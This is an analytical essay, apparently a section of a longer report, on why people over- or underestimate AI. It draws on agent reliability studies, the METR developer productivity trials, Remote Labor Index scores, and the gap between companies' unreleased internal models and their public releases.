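Questions about images produced 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on them than on text questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which covers 21 visual abilities, found that models were weakest at counting, with accuracy from 4.6% to 27.5%. All the models failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions, which looks more like a missing ability than inconsistency. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models, came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities but did worse than Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max on colour perception. AI's abilities are uneven, so an observer who assumes it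 can count the mugs in a photograph because it has proved famous theorems will overestimate it.

### Accuracy and consistency

Agents that act on a user's behalf need to perform consistently as well as score well on average. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They gave each agent the same tasks five times, reworded the instructions, changed details such as date formats, and deliberately made some of its tools fail. The tests included 165 tasks that involved web research and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds.

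Accuracy rose much faster than the researchers' overall reliability score. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Most agents coped well when a tool timed out, but many did worse when a customer asked for the same thing in different words.

The consistency part of the score needs some care. If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

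$$(2p-1)^2$$

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency that doesn't depend on accuracy, which is a sensible aim. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, and 0.36 if it succeeds either once or four times in five attempts. An agent could therefore improve from one success in five to four without its score changing, though users would notice the difference. So slow progress on consistency is compatible with fast progress in how often agents get the job done. This scoring may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they know more ways to solve a problem.

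Newer models did improve on some parts of reliability. Their stated confidence matched their accuracy better, and they broke fewer rules, such as those against unauthorised changes to a booking. But on the research tasks, models got no better at expressing more confidence in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and some of the newest got worse. A programmer who reads an agent's work can still use one that succeeds at 90% of tasks and can't tell which 10% it got wrong, but an airline can't safely let that agent issue refunds alone.

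Part of the unreliability in older results came from the tests. Other researchers found errors in 24 of the airline benchmark's original 50 tasks. Without those tasks, the agents were considerably more accurate and their confidence looked better justified, because a wrong answer key makes a correct, confident agent look overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, so better elicitation might have made the agents more dependable.

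### The METR developer trial

The best-known case of people overestimating AI involves professionals using it in their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR between February and June 2025. The trial recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

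Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier models at the time. The developers completed 246 tasks in total, averaging two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

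The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| | Change in time when developers could use AI | Time for a task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
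| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time with AI, but even the lower end is far from what the developers believed, and months of work had barely changed their minds. They could generally tell which tasks would take longer, since their forecasts for individual tasks had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged how AI affected those times.

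Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, so they used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and it did worse in projects as large as theirs. It also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which old quirks the code had to preserve. Finally, it wasn't reliable enough. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work.

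The developers probably didn't notice because they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

The developers overestimated how much AI helped them, but not necessarily what it could do. METR had early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their own could often write the core of a fix for these projects, but left out documentation and tests. A developer could therefore correctly expect the model to write the code and still overestimate the time she would save. METR (2025) considered people's poor estimates of their own speed-up a more robust lesson from the trial than the slowdown.

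### What METR has measured since

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers now took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

The developers' belief that AI was saving them 20% of their time was badly wrong in spring 2025, but by the first figure it may have been about right that winter. The intervals are wide, though, and METR also considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some refused to take part, and METR's cut in pay to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One said he avoided submitting work that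 AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates.

In a reanalysis titled *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated that AI sped up developers by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks where they had expected it to help a lot. The largest estimate for any one developer was 25%. The reanalysis doesn't settle how much AI speeds up developers, because it can't include tasks that nobody submitted.

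People's own estimates of how much AI helps them had meanwhile risen a great deal. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the *value* of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people start doing things that weren't worth the trouble before, such as building a dashboard for data they could have read in a table.

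There are good reasons to doubt that the gains were this large. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown, though the trial's participants did different work. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

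METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a design in which no one has to work without AI. Participants all tried to speed up the same program for training a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Claude Fable 5, from June. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on one task, and its results were easy to measure, which usually suits AI. It also didn't measure how either group would have done without AI. Still, it shows that four months of progress in models can make a large difference to people's work, so a trial from early 2025 is poor evidence about AI in late 2026.

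Companies that write code faster don't necessarily finish more products. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of more than 700 software companies, with data up to March 2026. After AI agents arrived, the companies wrote 30% more lines of code, but the researchers found no statistically significant rise in finished tasks or releases. The time between submitting a change and adding it to the product rose by 49%, and reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often.

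Longer reviews can cancel out the gain. For a hypothetical change that takes six hours to write and ten to get through review, halving the writing time saves three hours, but a 49% longer review adds almost five. A programmer could correctly report that she writes code twice as fast while her company takes longer to finish each change. An executive who took the 30% as a measure of AI's contribution would overestimate it, but one who saw only the flat releases might underestimate how well the agents write code.

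### From 2.5% to 41.3%

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators consider its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

In October 2025, AI could do about one freelance project in 40 to a professional standard, and anyone who expected it to do ten was overestimating it badly. Thirteen months later, the best model could do 16 or 17 in 40. An observer who remembered the first result and tripled it to allow for progress would still have expected only three.

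That is a little over four doublings, or one about every three months. The score can't keep doubling, since two more doublings would take it past 100%. The underlying improvement may have been smaller than it looks. If every project had 20 independent steps, a rise in the success rate per step from 83% to 96% would be enough to take the score from 2.5% to 41.3%. When a job has many steps that can fail, modest gains in reliability barely change the overall success rate for a long time, and then raise it sharply.

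Some of what she believed in 2025 still holds. If her view was simply that AI fails at most freelance projects, it was true in both years. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21% in Anthropic's table, so someone who used either model in November and guessed 20% was right about her own tool, but her guess was only about half the best model's score.

The 41.3% figure also doesn't mean that an agent can replace 41.3% of staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees. One possible reason is that much of an employee's work depends on knowing the organisation, whereas a freelance project comes with a brief written for an outsider. Employers also expect good results more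 often than 41.3% of the time.

### Striking examples

Some people argue that the public will always overestimate AI because it hears mainly about AI's best results. Companies show what worked, the media report what is surprising, and users post what amazed them, while few people share typical results because they are dull. As models improve, once-impressive results become typical, but attention moves to newer ones, so people keep expecting more than models typically deliver. People then assume that a model that did something impressive once can do it reliably, as they might with a person.

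An example with invented numbers shows how much selective posting could inflate an agent's apparent success rate. Suppose people try an agent on a task 10,000 times and it succeeds 2% of the time. If they post one in four of the 200 successes but only one in 500 of the 9,800 failures, readers will see 50 successes and about 20 failures. The agent will seem to succeed more than 70% of the time.

The spread of impressive successes could well explain why someone overrates an agent she has never used. It doesn't explain METR's trial, where developers overestimated AI after months of using it themselves. A larger problem with the explanation is that silly mistakes spread too. Posts about models failing simple questions were so popular that Kelly and colleagues could collect them for *Humanity's First Exam*. Readers will see mostly successes if they follow enthusiasts and mostly failures if they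 follow critics, so this selection could push people's estimates apart without making the average too high.

The evidence on what people believe is also mixed. The 80% time horizon measures fairly dependable performance, and the public's spring 2026 forecast of it was too low, whereas striking examples should have made the forecast too high.

### How quickly dependable performance catches up

An overestimate of reliability can also be measured in months. If someone sees an agent complete a task that it manages half the time, she may assume it will succeed 80% of the time. An agent's 50% time horizon is usually four to six times as long as its 80% time horizon, so her estimate is 2 to 2.6 doublings ahead of the truth. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, agents will reach the reliability she assumed in eight to ten months.

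People who need near-perfect results will wait much longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of eight hours. On the same curve, its 99% horizon is only about 12 minutes. That is more than seven doublings below the 50% horizon, and closing the gap would take about two and a half years. This estimate is rough because nobody has measured performance near 99% reliability well, and a few careless failures on easy tasks could change it a lot. Still, two people who disagree only about how many mistakes a job allows can also disagree about whether AI is nearly ready for it or years away.

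The evidence that AI is becoming more dependable is fairly strong. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October, which was higher than their March rate on tasks half as long. Kelly (2026), in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, reports significant progress on the exam's easy questions over the previous six months. Some of that may be a selection effect, because a question that a model once got wrong by bad luck will look easier for it the next time. Customers also spent nearly twice as much on AI in 2025 as forecasters had expected, which would be odd if it seldom worked. However, they may overestimate their gains, as the developers in METR's study did.

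These results are consistent with Rabanser and colleagues' findings, because an agent can succeed much more often while its remaining failures stay just as hard to predict. How much that matters depends on whether someone checks the work. Suppose a professional needs ten hours for a project and one hour to check an agent's attempt, and does the project herself if the attempt isn't good enough. Trying the agent first saves time on average if it succeeds more than 10% of the time. At the Remote Labor Index's 2.5% success rate, she would have lost about 45 minutes per project, while at 41.3% she saves about three hours. But if the first few projects turn out well and she stops checking, more than half of what she sends to clients will be worse than her own work.

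## Models and results that outsiders have not seen

AI companies have stronger models than the ones they have released, and they keep much of their evidence about progress private. A professional who checks all of an agent's work will soon know how good that agent is, but she can check only the agents she can buy. Even someone who judged every public model perfectly would therefore underestimate the best AI that exists.

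For any level of ability, this gap is the time between when a company first had a model at that level and when the public could first use one. It is easy to calculate from the two dates, but outsiders usually know only the later one. Nobody can calculate the gap for a company's newest model until the public can use a model at the same level.

### Nine weeks of restricted access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't put it on sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* lists Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase among the first recipients. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model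 of the same class, for general use.

The public waited 63 days. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2^(63/122), or about 1.4, in that time. The long-run doubling time of 207 days gives 1.2, and the fastest of METR's January figures, 89 days, gives 1.6. The tenfold yearly growth in *METR Time Horizons* gives 1.5. An outsider who knew exactly what the best public model could do in early June would have underestimated the time horizon of the best existing model by roughly these factors.

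The calculation assumes that Fable 5 was as capable as Mythos Preview, that progress was smooth, and that Anthropic had nothing comparable before 7 April. Testers had scored an earlier internal version, so the last assumption is certainly wrong and 63 days is a minimum. Progress wasn't smooth either, because the preview's 80% time horizon was about twice the previous record, a gain that would take four months at the same doubling time.

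Even a twofold error is small compared with the roughly eightfold error that somebody who last tried a chatbot a year ago would make. Restricted releases matter more to forecasters and other specialists who keep up with public models, because they make few larger errors.

For hacking, the wait continued after June. Anthropic explained that when Fable 5's filters detect a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2%, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched alongside Fable 5, in 36.7%. A customer who tried Fable 5 on a hacking problem could easily have concluded that claims about Mythos were exaggerated, even though Opus 4.8 had answered her.

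### How large the Mythos leap was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If the two models came out at about the same time, Mythos led GPT-5.5 by roughly four months, so an outsider who followed every company's releases was less far behind than one who only extended the trend.

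Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good at hacking. Epoch AI found that this was nearly true of the early internal version of Mythos, which some testers had used, but not of the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several older benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the models.

The seven-month lead is mostly in writing exploits, which turn a known weakness into a working attack. Finding unknown weaknesses is a separate skill, and Epoch AI couldn't tell how much better Mythos was at it. Among 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and a search on that scale might have found many of the same flaws with older models. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a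 useful test because its maintainers had already searched it with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

The model probably did save its users time. It could often confirm that a flaw was real by writing an exploit for it, which left fewer false alarms for people to investigate. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which had no product to sell, also found a clear improvement. The largest gains in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* were on simulated multi-step attacks. The evidence for a seven-month lead covers only one skill, however, so anyone who read about Mythos in April and concluded that secret models were that far ahead at everything would have overestimated the lead.

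### Models that companies keep for themselves

Anthropic at least announced Mythos. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had a more powerful model that it didn't intend to release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models by codename and says that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, described three internal models as better than any the public had seen. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so that may no longer be true of all three.

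The size of Model 2's lead depends on the test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi calculates that Model 2 was only about a month ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't try to give it many general skills. But Mythos 5 scored below the older Mythos Preview, which got 54.8%, so a difference of a few points on this test may not mean much.

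OpenAI has also used unreleased models for mathematics. In May 2026, one of them disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. On 4 December, OpenAI followed with six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

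Outsiders can check a proof without using the model that wrote it, so they don't have to trust OpenAI about these results. An observer who judged AI's mathematical ability only from the chatbots on sale that spring would probably not have expected the first result. The proofs are weaker evidence of how far ahead the internal models were. To measure that, OpenAI would need to say how many problems its models had tried and what the attempts cost, and somebody would have to give public models the same problems and budget. Public models have solved famous problems too. By July, Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*.

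Part of the advantage may come from how companies run their models. thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies use 10,000 times as much computing power to run them as ordinary users do. If so, a company could be well ahead of its customers even with the same model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the most detailed outside look at a company's internal progress, METR's staff examined data at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. From this work, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team wasn't unanimous and that it didn't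 try the unreleased models itself.

A change of pace can also be expressed as a lag. Suppose an observer knew exactly how good the models were in October 2025 and assumed that the old pace would continue. If the true pace was *s* times the old one, then after 12 months the models had passed her estimate

$$12\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

months earlier.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up *s* | Observer's lag after a year |
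|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of all developers' models | 1.4 | 3.4 months |
| Anthropic's scores, without its newest unreleased models | 1.7 | 4.9 months |
| Anthropic's scores, with those models | 1.9 | 5.7 months |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 | 6 months |
| Range that wouldn't surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 | 2.8 to 8 months |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's benchmark figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had already published because METR included newer models that the company hadn't launched. Including them added only about three weeks to the lag, but they were more useful for showing what kind of change had happened. From the public models alone, an observer could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise normal. That argument became harder to make once the later internal models stayed on the steeper line.

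Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the figure of 1.4 for all developers' models and METR's two possible explanations for why it is lower than the figure for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In either case, a doubling of Anthropic's pace doesn't mean that the whole industry's pace has doubled.

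The benchmark estimate is uncertain even for Anthropic. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not in the method. When METR changed its assumptions about task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks also consist of tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly in the period METR used for comparison.

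METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the current speed-up. It was much less sure of its estimate that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR sensibly gave these answers little weight, because the programmers in its own trial had judged their speed so badly.

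Because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgment. METR had seen all of the hidden evidence when it chose "about twice" and the range from 1.3 to 3. An outsider who raises the estimate because the hidden evidence might be more alarming than the published figures is therefore counting the same evidence twice.

### The August risk report

In at least one case, a company's public account was less striking than its private one. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, which said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up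 of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

The public sentence was true of that number but gave readers a poor idea of its size. A reader who took "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean about 1.5 would have calculated a lag of four months after a year, instead of nearly six. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low. METR disagreed about an early warning threshold, which it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed by then.

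Outsiders had a similar problem with the company's previous report, in February. It relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists as non-public evidence. Readers saw summaries of the results but couldn't check them.

### Why companies exaggerate and withhold

Ignoring unreleased models can make an estimate of the best existing AI too low, but not too high. Guessing what they can do could make it too high, especially if the guess relies on their owners' claims. AI companies profit when customers and investors think they are ahead, and Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock market launch in history when METR published its assessment.

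A company can more easily exaggerate a model's abilities when outsiders cannot test it. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden" and asked how much human help the model had in finding software flaws. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, estimated a 50% chance that they had been. Later tests by outsiders support a real leap in exploit writing, so the sceptic was wrong if he meant that the claims were baseless, but he was right to ask about human help.

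Companies also have reasons to say less than they know. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap. Those details would help outsiders judge how long the speed-up will last, so withholding them leaves outsiders less informed, even if his reason is good. A company may also hesitate to announce that it has reached a safety threshold. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic plans to be monitoring its AI development more closely, and to have made its models harder to steal, by the time it reaches its threshold for accelerated research.

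Anthropic meets that threshold if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to its research, as long as AI is a plausible cause. In early November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, but based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

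That statement is therefore partly a forecast that nobody can check yet. The company's staff expect much more from AI by 2030 than the public does, so its forecast may reflect the same optimism. METR's estimate of about twice the old pace is better evidence that something has already changed, although METR compared it with the average pace in an earlier period, which is easier to exceed than the fastest sustained pace.

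### How delays could widen the gap

If a company always waits the same number of months before releasing a model, its customers will miss more improvement during that wait when progress speeds up. This table shows how many times longer the time horizon of a company's best internal model would be than that of its best public one.

| Wait before release | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
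|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |

If the pace doubled once more, a four-month doubling time would shrink to two months, though nobody has measured one that short. A six-month wait for release would then leave the public with models an eighth as capable, by this measure, as the unreleased ones. At the four-month rate, a year-old impression is wrong by the same factor.

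Companies can also skip models, as Anthropic planned to do with Model 2. Suppose a company finishes a new model every two months but releases only every third one, two months after finishing it. Its newest public model would be two months old at launch and eight months old just before the next launch. Outsiders' estimates would fall steadily behind between launches and then catch up all at once, so part of each apparent leap would be several months of ordinary progress they hadn't seen.

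Meanwhile, the company's researchers would be using the unreleased models to build the next ones. If those models speed up their work, the company will move further ahead of anyone who has to rely on public models, including academics and smaller developers. A rival can limit the gap by releasing a comparable model, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-5.5, but not if all the leading companies withhold their best models.

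In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. If companies did that and kept the same release schedule, the public would fall less far behind, but the gap would grow if they kept training at full speed and only delayed releases. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic was holding back Model 2 but wasn't slowing development broadly.

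### What outsiders would need to know

It would help a great deal to know when a company finished training a model, when most of its staff could use it, and when the public could. Brinsa considers the date of staff access one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment because it puts a model that Anthropic never sold on the same timeline as its public ones. Companies would also have to test their internal and public models on the same version of a benchmark, with the same tools and computing budget, and on tasks hard enough to distinguish them. Without these conditions, the results can be very misleading, as the early comparisons of Mythos with GPT-5.5 show.

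A company could still exaggerate its own scores, so independent testers need to use the models. METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report was about the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes, but testers with the same access could also measure how far those models were ahead of the public ones.

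The terms of access also affect what outsiders learn. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, although it did neither. If companies can veto reviews secretly, the published ones may be more favourable than the rest. For the November assessment, METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its own conclusions depended on that evidence, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence was missing.

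Much of this information could be published late and still be useful. A company could wait until a model was obsolete before publishing its dates and scores, which would tell rivals little about how to build the next one. Suppose it disclosed each year how long its staff had used the previous year's models before the public could, and the average was four months. If ability doubled every four months, an observer would know to double any estimate of the company's current ability based on its newest public model. She could then use the next year's figures to check whether that correction had been too large or too small.
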